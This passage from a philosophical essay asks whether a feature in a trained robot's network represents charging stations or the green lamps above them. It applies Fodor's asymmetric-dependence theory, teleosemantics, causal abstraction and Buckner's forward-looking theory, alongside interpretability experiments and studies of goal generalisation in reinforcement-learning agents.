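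The engineers could make the same error. Suppose they got the rates of 5% and 89% by silencing lamp channels in the network's sixth layer and station channels in its second. They should then try silencing lamp channels in the second layer. If this stops lamps but leaves lone stations at 57%, the station signal joins the lamp signal between those layers, and the two links are independent. The engineers can conclude that F represents lamps only if they find that every cut inside the network that stops lamps also stops stations. They should leave out changes to the objects themselves, such as blue bulbs, because those always separate the two.

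Fodor could reply to Cummins by specifying how to break each link. Cummins admits he has no conclusive answer to this, but doubts that such a carefully arranged pair of conditions could explain why a state means *mouse*. The engineers treat both objects alike, which removes the suspicion that someone has arranged the test to give the desired answer.

But equal treatment can lead the test to miss a station feature. Suppose the network recognizes a lamp early on and, several layers later, treats it as a sign that a station is near. This looks like a station feature in a robot that infers stations too readily. Cutting the station channels early in the network would leave the inference from lamps intact, so the two links would count as independent. Similarly, the question about Fido makes people think of dogs through hearing, and that path could survive damage to whatever lets them recognize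 dogs by sight. So if the engineers find that neither link depends on the other, they should not rule out that the feature represents a station.

### Objects that the robot can't tell apart

People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could distinguish. Anything that stopped jadeite from making people think of jade would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. Each link depends on the other, so neither is basic and the theory can't give either mineral as the content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory can't give jade as the content either, because breaking the link from either mineral would also break the link from jade.

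Fodor answered a similar objection about water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same. He argued that people intend "water" to apply only to the same kind of stuff as their local samples, so they would stop applying it to XYZ if they could tell the two apart. This makes the XYZ link depend on the water link. Rønning objects that an intention already has content, so it can't help explain where content comes from. The robot may also have no such intention.

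In other cases Fodor accepted a disjunctive answer. Lynne Rudder Baker imagined a woman who has met only robot-cats, which look and behave like cats, and then meets a real cat. Fodor said her "cat" state is true of both. He denied that it expresses the concept "cat or robot-cat", because she lacks the separate concepts she would need to combine. By the same reasoning, F could be correct for both stations and lamps in a network that has no separate representation of either.

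Fodor also appealed to what a creature can distinguish. Frogs snap at both flies and small black dots, and their perceptual system cannot distinguish the two, so he concluded that the frog's state represents black dots. Macbeth mistakes the appearance of a dagger for a dagger, but humans can sometimes tell these apart, so Macbeth's state represents daggers.

The robot might resemble either of Fodor's examples. With its weights fixed, it may keep responding to a lone lamp from every angle, as a frog keeps snapping at dots. If it can still learn, a few hundred corrections might change this. To apply Fodor's distinction, the engineers would have to decide whether the robot's capacity to learn counts as part of its perceptual system, and his examples don't settle that.

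### The lamp or its image

A lamp makes F fire only by producing an image in the camera. If lamps had blue bulbs, they would no longer make F fire, but a green image still would. If green images stopped making F fire, lamps would stop too. The link from lamps to F therefore depends on the link from green images to F, and not the reverse. By the same reasoning that a thought of smoke represents smoke rather than fire, F should represent the image rather than the lamp.

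One reply is that a lamp produces many different images. Breaking the link from any one image wouldn't break the link from the lamp, so no single image is basic. But the lamp isn't basic either, because breaking its link needn't break the link from any image. The theory would then assign no content.

Another candidate for the state's content, which Dretske also faced, is the disjunction of all the images. Fodor answered that this list is open-ended, because someone who knows enough about cows can recognize one from almost any glimpse or whiff, and that an open-ended list can't be a state's content. Boghossian has doubts about this answer but accepts it for the sake of argument. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge both of Fodor's reasons for excluding sensory stimulation.

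His answer is weaker for a network than for a person. A camera with 64 × 64 pixels and 256 levels in each of three colours can produce only a finite number of images, although that number has nearly 30,000 digits. Fixed weights determine a complete list of the images that make F fire. The engineers also face a simpler rival interpretation, "green patch near the top", which needs no list.

They can still limit the candidates for what F represents to objects outside the camera, as Boghossian does on Fodor's behalf, but then the test can't count as evidence that F represents the lamp rather than its image.

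### Setting the feature by hand

A well-placed electrode could probably produce almost any brain state, including one that represents dogs. It would do so even if dogs had no effect on that state, so this causal link doesn't depend on the one from dogs, and the state fails Fodor's conditions. Adams and Aizawa raised this objection in 1994. If it holds for nearly all brain states, Fodor's theory applies to very few of them.

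The counterpart for a network is an activation edit, such as the change to a single number that steered the maze-solving mouse. An edit can raise F even when both the lamp route and the station route are silenced. Since engineers can edit any feature in any network, every feature would fail the test.

Fodor's wording suggests a way out for features that nobody has edited, which is most of them, because only things that *actually* cause the state have to depend on the basic link. This doesn't help with F, because the engineers edited it when they checked that it steers the robot, and it is hard to believe that the edit made F lose its content.

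A better reply is to count only causes that act through the camera. A network's input layer provides a clear boundary for this, whereas for a brain it may be difficult to say which causes arrive in the normal way without discussing what the senses are for. The restriction still admits images that look like noise but that a program has computed to make F fire. The engineers can test such an image as they would any other object, by silencing the lamp route and checking whether the image still makes F fire. If it does, F has a cause that doesn't depend on lamps, and the theory can't give "lamp" as F's content.

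### What would have to be different?

In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam mainly objects to the "if" statements on which Fodor's theory rests. If pictures of cats didn't make people say "cat", the reason might be that most people didn't know what cats look like. In that case cats wouldn't make them say it either, so the dependence would run both ways. Putnam allows that Fodor could require only that cats *sometimes* cause the word, since a few specialists would still recognize them.

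Putnam's example of soldiers is closer to the robot's case. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If they didn't, the word would probably mean something else, since a world in which people could spot every impostor would be very unlike ours. But then real soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either. Like an impostor, a proxy produces the same response as the target because the two are hard to tell apart. If lone lamps didn't make F fire, the network might have better vision, or it might never have learned to respond to stations or lamps at all. Stations would make F fire in the first network but not in the second.

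Putnam says he would respond to such questions by asking, "What situation do you have in mind?" The engineers can answer precisely by listing the channels they silenced and the values they used. Their question therefore has a definite answer, which may not be true of questions about what people would say. But silencing different channels or using different values can give a different answer, and Fodor's theory doesn't determine which channels and values to choose.

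Putnam also argues that what we call a cause depends on our interests. After a heart attack, we might blame high blood pressure or a lack of exercise, depending on what we want to know. If F fires in a dim corridor, both the lamp and the dimness may contribute. The engineers treat the lamp as the cause because they are asking about lamps.

### Does the dependence rest on meaning?

Brain chemistry seems to provide no reason why foxes should affect a state only because dogs do. The natural explanation is that the state means *dog* and people mistake foxes for dogs. But this explanation assumes the meaning that Fodor wanted to explain by the dependence. Several philosophers have made this objection, and Cummins also suspects that the theory reverses the order of explanation.

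Shared appearances provide a partial answer. Shrews cause the "mouse" state because they look like mice, and we can describe the path from that look to the state without mentioning meaning. We could do the same for the robot with a wiring diagram, which would show whether a station's status light reaches F through channels that lamps also use.

The circularity returns if the engineers choose a cut by interpreting the channels. If they silence a group of channels because they have labeled it "the lamp detector", they have assumed a content for those channels in order to find the content of F. To avoid this, they should identify the lamp route only by finding which channels change when a lamp is added and affect F through that change.

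Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not as necessary. Causal theorists commonly concede this because people can think about things that don't cause anything, such as addition. So if F fails the conditions, because neither link depends on the other or each depends on the other, the engineers can't conclude that F has no content. Fodor could likewise say that his theory doesn't apply to states that an electrode can produce. But if an electrode can produce every state in a brain, and an edit can produce every state in a network, the theory would apply to nothing.

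## Asking what training selected the feature for

The tests so far examine the network after training has ended, but its present responses may not reveal what a state was for. Broomhilda, for example, practised on shrews in order to catch mice. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on its function, and a thing's function is usually the effect for which things of its type were selected. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping kept hearts in the population, so only pumping is their function.

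This leaves room for error, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The pineal gland has the function of releasing the hormone melatonin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even when damage prevents it from doing so. Its function depends on its history rather than its present condition. Similarly, if training selected F for helping the robot reach stations, F keeps that function in a corridor that contains only a lamp.

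### The frog, the fly and the pellet

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is often a fly, but in a laboratory it may be an inedible pellet. A signal from the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether that signal is mistaken when the object is a pellet.

Millikan starts with the *consumer*, her term for the system that uses a signal. In her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that catches prey is the consumer. To find the signal's content, we ask what this machinery did in the past that kept it in existence, and what the signal had to correspond to for the machinery to succeed in the usual way. The machinery persisted because it fed frogs, and it fed them when the signal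 corresponded to food. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at a particular spot, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

On Millikan's theory, the signal need not have corresponded to food most of the time, only often enough for frogs to benefit. The theory therefore allows F to be a poor station feature that lamps trigger more reliably than stations do, which the informational theories could not allow.

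Millikan's critics object that a successful meal required more than food. It also required oxygen, gravity, a fly without disease and the absence of a nearby crow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan's defenders can exclude oxygen and gravity because those conditions hold whether or not the signal occurs. Millikan herself replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about the disease or the crow, so the visual system can't have the function of indicating them.

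Karen Neander starts instead with the producer of the signal, the visual system, and asks what it was selected to respond to. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It favoured frogs whose visual systems signalled in response to small, dark, moving things. On Neander's theory the signal represents such things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake. The signal can still be wrong, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are not small, dark things. Neander argues that her answer fits the science of vision, which explains how animals pick out surface features before anything deeper.

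Nicholas Shea's theory bases content on what explains a system's success. It applies to systems that produce some outcome *robustly*, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Some process must also have *stabilized* the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. The system's internal states must stand in relations to the world that it can exploit, such as correlations. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the system achieved the stabilized outcome. If the outcome is a fed frog, the signal's correlation with food explains it more directly than its correlation with dark specks does, so Shea's theory probably gives the same answer as Millikan's in this case. It is more practical for neural networks because it doesn't require dividing the system into a producer and a consumer.

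Others combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that contributed to the signal's selection. The robot's equivalent is the conjunction "station under a green lamp".

### Does reward learning select anything?

Nobody bred the robot, so these theories apply to F only if training counts as a form of selection. Garson and Papineau argue in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that reward learning in animals does count, using an example close to the robot's. A rat enters a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and each connects to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it tries red things but not when it tries blue ones, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears.

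The surviving connection now has the function of causing the rat to feed, because that effect explains why it survived. Garson and Papineau say that on Millikan's approach the connection's activity represents "edible", since eating succeeds only if the thing is edible, whereas on Neander's it represents "red". They don't choose between the two. The red colour corresponds to the robot's lamp, and the food to its station.

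One objection is that nothing in the rat's brain reproduced. Justine Kingsbury argued that selection requires copying, and that a process which only keeps some things and drops others is sorting. When a person weighs two hypotheses and rejects one, for example, the remaining hypothesis has not reproduced. Garson and Papineau reply that the restriction is arbitrary. If one connection outlasts others because of its effect, that effect explains why the connection is there, which is what a function should explain.

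Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, fits this picture less neatly because it makes many small changes to the strengths of connections rather than copying or removing them. In reward learning, though, the robot does try different actions, and a connection grows stronger if it contributed to actions that went better than expected, so its present strength is due to its past effects. In supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct answer, the program calculates which change would have improved the answer without trying any alternative. That is harder to call selection, but it is still feedback that stabilizes successful behaviour, which is all Shea's theory requires. Landau and Keren likewise take Shea's view to allow functions that arise from learning or design without biological evolution.

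*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes as influential the view that training confers functions, but it argues instead for functions that come from people's purposes. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argued that the content of a trained network's states depends partly on how those states developed, and on the network's outputs as well as its inputs.

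A simplified network shows what a reward can and can't select. Suppose F adds up signals from two channels, one that responds to stations and one that responds to lamps. Let $x_i$ be the activity of a channel and $w_i$ the strength of its connection to F. After each trip, training changes that strength by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\delta\,x_i$$

where η sets the size of the steps. The term δ combines how much better than expected the trip went with how far F favoured the actions that the robot took.

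Suppose the lamp channel has an activity of 0.6 on every training frame that shows the two objects, and the station channel 0.4, because lamps are brighter. Both connection strengths start at zero, and the same δ multiplies both activities, so the lamp connection ends up 1.5 times as strong as the station connection. Each channel's contribution to F is its strength times its activity, so the lamp supplies 69% of F's input and the station 31%. The lamp connection grew more even though the reward program gave nothing for lamps, because the update depends on how active each channel was when reward came and has no term for which object caused the reward.

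### Stations by one history, lamps by another

Each side in the frog dispute can therefore use the robot's training to support its view. The table is based on the assumption that lamps were the main cause of F's firing during training.

| Theory | What it asks about training | Content of F | F fires at a lone lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What did F have to correspond to for the steering to earn reward? | Station | Wrong |
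| Neander | What did training select F to respond to? | Lamp | Correct |
| Shea | Which relation explains the robot's stabilized success? | Probably station | Wrong |

Millikan excludes diseased flies and crows because the frog can't detect them. But the robot can detect lamps, and a lamp was present on every rewarded trip, so her reason doesn't exclude "station under a lamp". A better reason to exclude it is that the lamp didn't affect whether the robot got the reward once it had arrived.

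The reward program provides the evidence for Millikan's answer. The engineers can run it on two simulated trips, one to a station without a lamp and one to a lamp without a station, and it will reward only the first. They need to examine F only to check that it steers the robot.

Neander's answer requires evidence about what caused F to fire during training, which the engineers can obtain if they saved copies of the network as it trained. They take a copy from the second week, for example, show it ordinary training frames, and silence each route in turn. Suppose F fires on 95% of frames with both objects, on 12% once they silence the lamp route, and on 94% once they silence the station route. At that stage training was strengthening a response to lamps. The order of learning is also evidence here, although Fodor's synchronic condition made it irrelevant. If F's response to lone stations appeared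 only in the final week, when its connections to the steering had almost stopped changing, that response had little to do with why training selected F.

They should also remove F from the early copy and see whether the robot reaches fewer stations. If it doesn't, training may not have selected F for anything, and F may have persisted as a by-product, like the heart's thump.

Neander's theory also handles the lamp's image better than the earlier theories did. When a system was selected to respond both to an object and to its nearer effects, she asks which response was selected as a means to the other. Responding to the light from a fly was selected because it was a way of responding to the fly, not the other way round. By the same reasoning, F represents lamps rather than green patches in the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics doubt whether this condition fits with the rest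 of her theory. The condition also can't show that F represents the station rather than the lamp, because the lamp only stood in the same place as the station and isn't a stage in a causal chain from the station to F.

Now imagine a second robot whose engineers rewarded it for reaching the green lamp but otherwise trained it in exactly the same way, with the same frames and the same random seed. Because the robot always reached the lamp and the station together in training, every reward and weight change would be the same as the first robot's, and the two finished networks would have identical weights. On Millikan's theory, F represents stations in the first robot and lamps in the second. On Neander's theory, it represents lamps in both.

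When both robots drive to a lone lamp and stop, only the first has made a mistake on Millikan's theory. No experiment on the finished networks could reveal this difference. Teleosemanticists generally accept that physical duplicates can differ in content. The usual objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of a person that forms by accident in a swamp. It has no history of selection, so on the standard theories it has no beliefs, even though it would seem normal to the person's friends. Some defenders reply that such cases mislead us because they look designed.

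The twin robots are less fanciful than Swampman because anyone could build them. The difference between them doesn't help predict where a robot will go, and Neander's content is better for that purpose. Millikan's content helps explain why the robot has F. Responding to lamps was useful to the first robot only because stations stood under the lamps.

### Can selection tell a station from a lamp?

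Fodor thought the whole approach rested on a confusion between *selection* and *selection for*, which he distinguishes in *Against Darwinism*. If all the flies in a pond are small black nuisances, and all the small black nuisances are flies, then any process that selects frogs that catch flies also selects frogs that catch small black nuisances. It doesn't follow that the process selects them *for* catching small black nuisances. Content requires the finer notion, *selection for*, and Fodor denied that natural selection can supply it.

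Fodor's example of selecting for one trait rather than another that comes with it is a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The flowers that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, so she also selects plants with elaborate roots. But she selects them for their price, because price is what she has in mind. If the best-selling zinnias had short roots, she would choose those. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so Fodor asks what could settle whether it would still have favoured frogs that snap at black specks if most of the specks had been pellets.

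One answer is that only some of the coinciding properties helped cause selection. A fly keeps a frog alive because it contains nutrients, and a black speck without nutrients would not. Fodor grants that selecting creatures for a trait implies that the trait helped cause their selection, but he objects that a correlation between the trait and survival doesn't establish that the trait played this causal role.

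The robot's engineers don't have to rely on the correlation, because they have the reward program. It checks for a station, so a lamp alone would have produced no reward. The answer also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, because the program would have returned the same values even if its author had misunderstood the assignment. Fodor's objection therefore does not show that training could not have favoured the station over the lamp.

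However, this causal reply excludes only properties that played no part in causing the reward, and several others did play a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes antelopes whose altered haemoglobin helped them take up oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, which improved their health and their chances of breeding. All these effects contributed to the selection of the trait. Similarly, on a successful trip, the robot reaches a station, its charging contacts touch, and the program records a reward. The causal reply therefore rules out the lamp but not "station", "contacts touching" or "whatever brings reward".

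We can also know what caused the reward without knowing what caused F to fire on the rewarded trips. Both questions have definite answers, and for F the answers differ. Millikan and Neander could agree on every causal fact about the robot's training and still disagree about what F represents, because they disagree about which of those facts determine its content.

### A lone lamp before training ended

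Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period raises a different problem. F would very probably have fired if a lone lamp had appeared in the robot's last week of training, so F never carried the information that a station was there.

The trip would have brought no reward, so δ would have been negative and the lamp connection would have weakened slightly. But one failed trip after thousands of successful ones would have left F almost unchanged. In some of the grid worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, proxy-seeking persisted until about one training level in ten separated the proxy from the target. So we can't assume that the reward program would have trained the error away just because the error would have weakened the connection.

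Dretske later changed the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, from 1986 on he held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which for learned states is what learning recruited it to indicate. The hypothetical lamp then matters much less, because a function depends on what actually contributed to selection, and every trip that strengthened F ended at a station. F would also have fired for a lone lamp, but this shows only that it would have performed its function badly in other surroundings.

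The change also allows errors during training. One objection to Dretske, made in notes from the University of Houston, is that his learning period makes error impossible just when we would expect the most errors. If content comes from function, F can already be wrong on the 2% of training frames that show neither object but make it fire.

But Dretske saw that functions brought back the original problem in another form. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud free of the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate safe mud, they have misrepresented where it is; if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have done so correctly. Either description of their function seems to fit, because selection favoured the magnets for indicating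 the mud by way of the field. The lamp has the same relation to the station as the field has to the mud. Dretske's remedy was learning that keeps adding new ways of detecting the same object, which F largely lacks because it had only one short period of training.

### What a word embedding describes

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), applies a Millikan-style theory to a particular trained network. An *embedding* is the list of numbers a language-processing network uses to stand for a word. Umeå University's abstract for an earlier talk of the same title identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. One version of Word2Vec predicts the words around a given word in a text. Training adjusts the embeddings to improve those predictions, so words that appear in similar contexts, such as "lamp" and "lantern", end up with similar embeddings.

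The embedding for "lamp" correlates with facts about lamps, such as that they give light, and with facts about text, such as that "lamp" often occurs near "light". Mallory concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. A consumer-based theory leads to the same conclusion if we treat the predicting part of the network as the consumer. Its predictions succeeded when an embedding matched the contexts in which the word usually appears, and a text full of falsehoods about lamps would have trained the network just as well. It is also disputed whether larger models trained on text were selected to represent the world.

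Mallory classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. Mallory also applies Millikan's requirement that representations belong to a system in which changes to the sign correspond to changes in what it signifies. In a honeybee's waggle dance, for example, a change in the direction of the waggle corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar. Mallory argues that embeddings meet this requirement because moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in the contexts described.

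The analysis also distinguishes what a whole embedding represents from what its individual features represent. The robot's engineers may need the same distinction if the steering uses a pattern of activity across many channels, of which F is only one. That pattern might represent a station to the left even though F alone represents something less specific.

### Agents trained on coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how well a record of rewards predicts what an agent will pursue. Their agents searched small mazes for an object, receiving a reward of 1 for reaching the right one and −0.1 for every other step. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of every agent on a second object, which gave 96 two-stage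 agents and a total of 108.

In training, the colour and shape of the rewarded object always occurred together, but the tests separated them. The researchers put two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes, and counted how often the agent reached each one first. They did this for every pair from a set of 24 objects, which made 276 test environments. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been rewarded for.

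They first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would favour in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy. This is an average over a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in view. The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences, but because the scores were fitted to the agents' own choices, this result doesn't show that training history predicts those preferences.

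Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects of other shapes, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Each agent had earned its rewards from a single red object with a fixed shape, so the reward record alone can't explain why one chose by shape and the other by colour. The difference comes from how easily this kind of network picks up each feature. Crosses were the most noticeable feature and black the least, probably because the maze walls were also black.

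The causal reply to Fodor does not help decide between redness and the cross shape, because both belonged to the same rewarded object and no training episode gives a reason to credit one over the other. The reply works for a station and a lamp because they are separate objects and only one of them brought the reward.

Brown and Young built a model to predict preferences from training. It gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how reward changes those values. The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent, and most of them describe how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. Apart from that confusion, a feature's share of the learned value grows with the square of its noticeability, as it did for the robot's two channels. With the fitted numbers and all values starting from zero, the shape supplies about 67% of the value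 of a red cross but only 44% of the value of a red diamond.

The table shows how often versions of the model predicted the favoured object correctly. The first column of figures includes the possibility that the agent reaches neither object, and the second leaves it out.

| What the model uses | Neither object possible | Two objects only |
|---|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
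| All stages, ignoring order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| All stages, without confusion between features | 84.16% | 75.26% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

The last row is by far the worst, because preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Early training could also prevent later learning. Agents trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than agents trained on red crosses alone did. The update rule for F suggests why. If going to red things already earns the reward, the agent expects it, so δ is close to zero and the cross shape gains little value. Similarly, a robot that had learned to approach green lamps in an earlier job might never learn much about the stations under them.

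Each agent had a single random seed, and all of them used the same type of network in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young measured the agents' choices but did not look for features inside them, so a preference for red doesn't establish that some feature represents red. Still, the results count against inferring a feature's content from the reward program alone. Engineers can use the program to find out what training rewarded, which is what they need to apply Millikan's theory. To apply Neander's theory, they need to find out what the network came to respond to, and for that they must also know what it detects most easily and what it learned before.

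The surviving preferences raise a further problem for any theory based on selection, because functions can lapse. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that evolution selected for flight, but they no longer have that function, so some philosophers count only recent selection. The second stage of training on red crosses did nothing to maintain or penalize the preference for blue diamonds, because no blue diamonds appeared. If only recent selection counts, a feature behind that preference may have lost its function, and therefore its content, even though it still sends the agent towards blue diamonds.

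## Asking how the feature is used and corrected after training

Williams and colleagues ask whether a state's content depends on its relation to inputs, training examples, behaviour or the network's other states. The tests so far have dealt mainly with inputs and training. The engineers can also examine what the rest of the network does when F fires, how further learning would change F, and what people use the robot for. These approaches don't depend on how F arose in training, so they could assign content even to a network that came into existence by accident, as Swampman did. According to Landau and Keren, however, Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled contents.

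### What the network predicts when F fires

A person who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a mane when someone shines a torch on it. Someone thinking only "horse or cow" would not be surprised to see horns. People's later expectations are therefore evidence of what they took the animal to be.

A station provides things that a lamp doesn't, including a docking plate near the floor and a battery reading that rises on contact. Suppose the robot's network forecasts its next few camera frames and battery readings as well as choosing actions. The engineers can then test F as follows:

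1. They put a crate in front of a lone lamp so that it hides the floor underneath, and record the forecasts as the robot approaches.
2. They repeat the approach while holding F at the value it has in an empty corridor. If the forecast of a rising charge disappears, F was helping to produce it. They also hold a few unrelated features fixed for comparison.
3. They move the crate so that the bare floor comes into view, and record F and the forecasts again.
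4. They show the robot a lone station with the space above it hidden, and then reveal that there is no lamp.

A forecast of charging in the first two steps is weaker evidence that F represents stations than it seems. Every lamp in training stood above a station, so a network in which F represents lamps could also have learned that charging follows lamps. At a lamp with no station, F would then be correct, and the network's mistake would be inferring from F that it will be charged. A network in which F represents "station or lamp" would make the same forecast, because it never encountered a lamp without a charge in training.

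The last two steps are more informative, because a state that represents something should change when the network detects that the thing is absent.

| Content of F | Lamp in view, then bare floor under it | Station in view, then no lamp above it |
|---|---|---|
| Station | F falls | F stays high |
| Lamp | F stays high | F falls |
| Station or lamp | F stays high | F stays high |
| Station under a lamp | F falls | F falls |

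F might stay high only because the network can't recognize bare floor. We can check this using the network's forecasts. If the network stops forecasting a docking plate while F stays high, it has recognized the bare floor, and F probably doesn't represent the station.

The engineers may already have some of this evidence. Suppose the floor was hidden in half of their lone-lamp frames, and F fired on 97% of the frames where it was hidden and 83% of the frames where it was visible. A clear view of the floor then lowers F's firing rate only modestly, which counts against "station".

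The table treats F as a detector. If F is purely a goal, its activation need not fall when the object is absent, just as people still want coffee after they find the jar empty. In that case, the engineers should check whether the robot drives on after it detects the bare floor. If the network makes no forecasts, they can also use behaviour, such as whether the robot lowers its charging arm before it reaches the lamp.

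### Content from a role in a computation

The downstream test fits theories on which a state's content depends on its causes and effects within a larger system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this idea for neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare a network with a much smaller causal model, made up of a few variables and rules for how each depends on the others.

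Their main example is a task with two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple model of the task has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and a third that compares the first two. A network implements this model if editing the network has the same effects as making the corresponding edits to the model:

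$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L is the network, H is the model, i is an edit to the network and ω(i) is the corresponding edit to the model. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the edit, and τ translates the network's values into the model's. The part of the network that corresponds to "the faces match" can then represent that the faces match, but only if it carries that information, the network uses the information in the task, and the part can be wrong.

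For the robot, the engineers might write a model in which a variable, "station ahead", makes the robot drive forward and forecast a rising charge when its value is "yes". They copy F's value from a frame with a station into a run on an empty corridor, and the robot does both, as the model predicts. When the robot sees a lamp but no station, the model's variable is "no", but F has the value it normally has for "yes", and the rest of the network responds as it would to a station. It seems natural to call this a misrepresentation.

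But a model with the variable "station or lamp" predicts the same effects of editing F and also gets the lone lamp right. Geiger and colleagues recognize that if a network implements a model almost perfectly, someone can remove the error by building the exception into the model. They conclude that there can be misrepresentation only if we have some reason to prefer a less accurate model. They suggest that the larger system may tend to correct the exception as an error, or that a simpler model may predict more. Simplicity isn't a reason to prefer "station" here, because "lamp" is just as simple and fits F's responses better.

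The account also takes as given what the network's inputs and outputs represent. This is fairly harmless for a forecast of the battery reading, because the engineers can compare the forecast with the actual reading. It is more of a problem for the camera input, because the engineers are trying to find out, among other things, whether that input represents a lamp or a green patch.

It is also hard to decide which parts of a network may count as a variable, because trained networks spread information across many neurons. In the matching task, researchers found the model's variables only after *rotating* the activations, that is, describing them along new directions. But if researchers may use any transformation, however complicated, the account becomes too permissive. Geiger and colleagues report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly weak conditions, every network that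 performs a task implements every algorithm for it. A "station" model and a "lamp" model give the same answers on the robot's training frames, so the robot's network could implement both on those frames.

Geiger and colleagues accept this result, but they distinguish implementing a model from being well explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs and after further learning. For example, a child who really compares two relations should manage the matching task with arrows instead of faces. Similarly, the engineers could replace the docking plate with a charging cable, let the robot learn to use it, and see whether F and its effects carry over. They should also prefer simple transformations, such as rotations, because an elaborate one may fit only the frames they used to find it.

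### Where the robot's own errors would push F

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) holds that a state represents the property that the system's own error-correcting learning would most probably make the state better at indicating, given the system's environment.

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't explain why her mental state meant *cat* rather than *cat or tiger*. But children reliably learn the difference once they discover the mistake. On Buckner's theory, her mental state therefore meant *cat* even before she learned the difference.

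Buckner has in mind learning by prediction. An animal that mistakes a decoy for a duck predicts quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it changes how much weight it gives to each sign of a duck. It doesn't need a teacher to tell it that there was no duck. Buckner excludes supervised learning because the programmer who supplied the right answers would be supplying what a theory of content is supposed to explain.

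To apply Buckner's theory, the engineers continue training the robot in corridors that contain only a lamp, only a station, both or neither. They switch off the reward and let only errors in the network's own forecasts change its weights. Suppose F's firing rate rises from 60% to 95% for lone stations and falls from 90% to 5% for lone lamps. On Buckner's theory, F already represented stations before this extra training, and its responses to lone lamps were errors.

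One run isn't enough, because the theory requires the outcome to be systematically likely. The engineers should start again from the same network 20 times, with the corridors in a different order each time. If F comes to indicate stations in 19 runs, they have good evidence that F means "station". If the runs divide 11 to 9, F may be poised between the two contents. Buckner allows for such cases, and says learning might also split one state into two.

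It isn't obvious that F would become more specific to stations. Buckner describes two pressures on a network with limited room for representations, one to separate cues that predict different things and one to merge cues that predict the same things. Lamps and stations predicted the same things in the robot's original training, so there was little pressure to separate them. Encountering lamps without stations creates that pressure, but the network could respond by turning F into a better lamp feature and developing another feature for stations. This may well be the smaller change, because F already responds more reliably to lamps.

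Buckner also describes a raven experiment that suggests a more demanding test. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching, but they might be responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Researchers taught ravens to look through a peephole and steal food they had seen an experimenter hide. Later, the ravens hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of an unseen raven. They behaved as they did when another raven could see them, although there was no gaze to detect. Buckner takes this as evidence that they represent *seeing*, though not all sceptics agree.

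The engineers could similarly teach the robot that stations hum, using only stations without lamps. If F then fires when the robot hears a hum from a dark corridor, and the robot acts as if a station were there, F now responds to a sign of stations that has nothing to do with green light. "Green lamp" would then be a poor description of F. Whether it was already a poor description before the extra training depends on whether that training revealed F's content or changed it.

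### Does further training reveal the content or change it?

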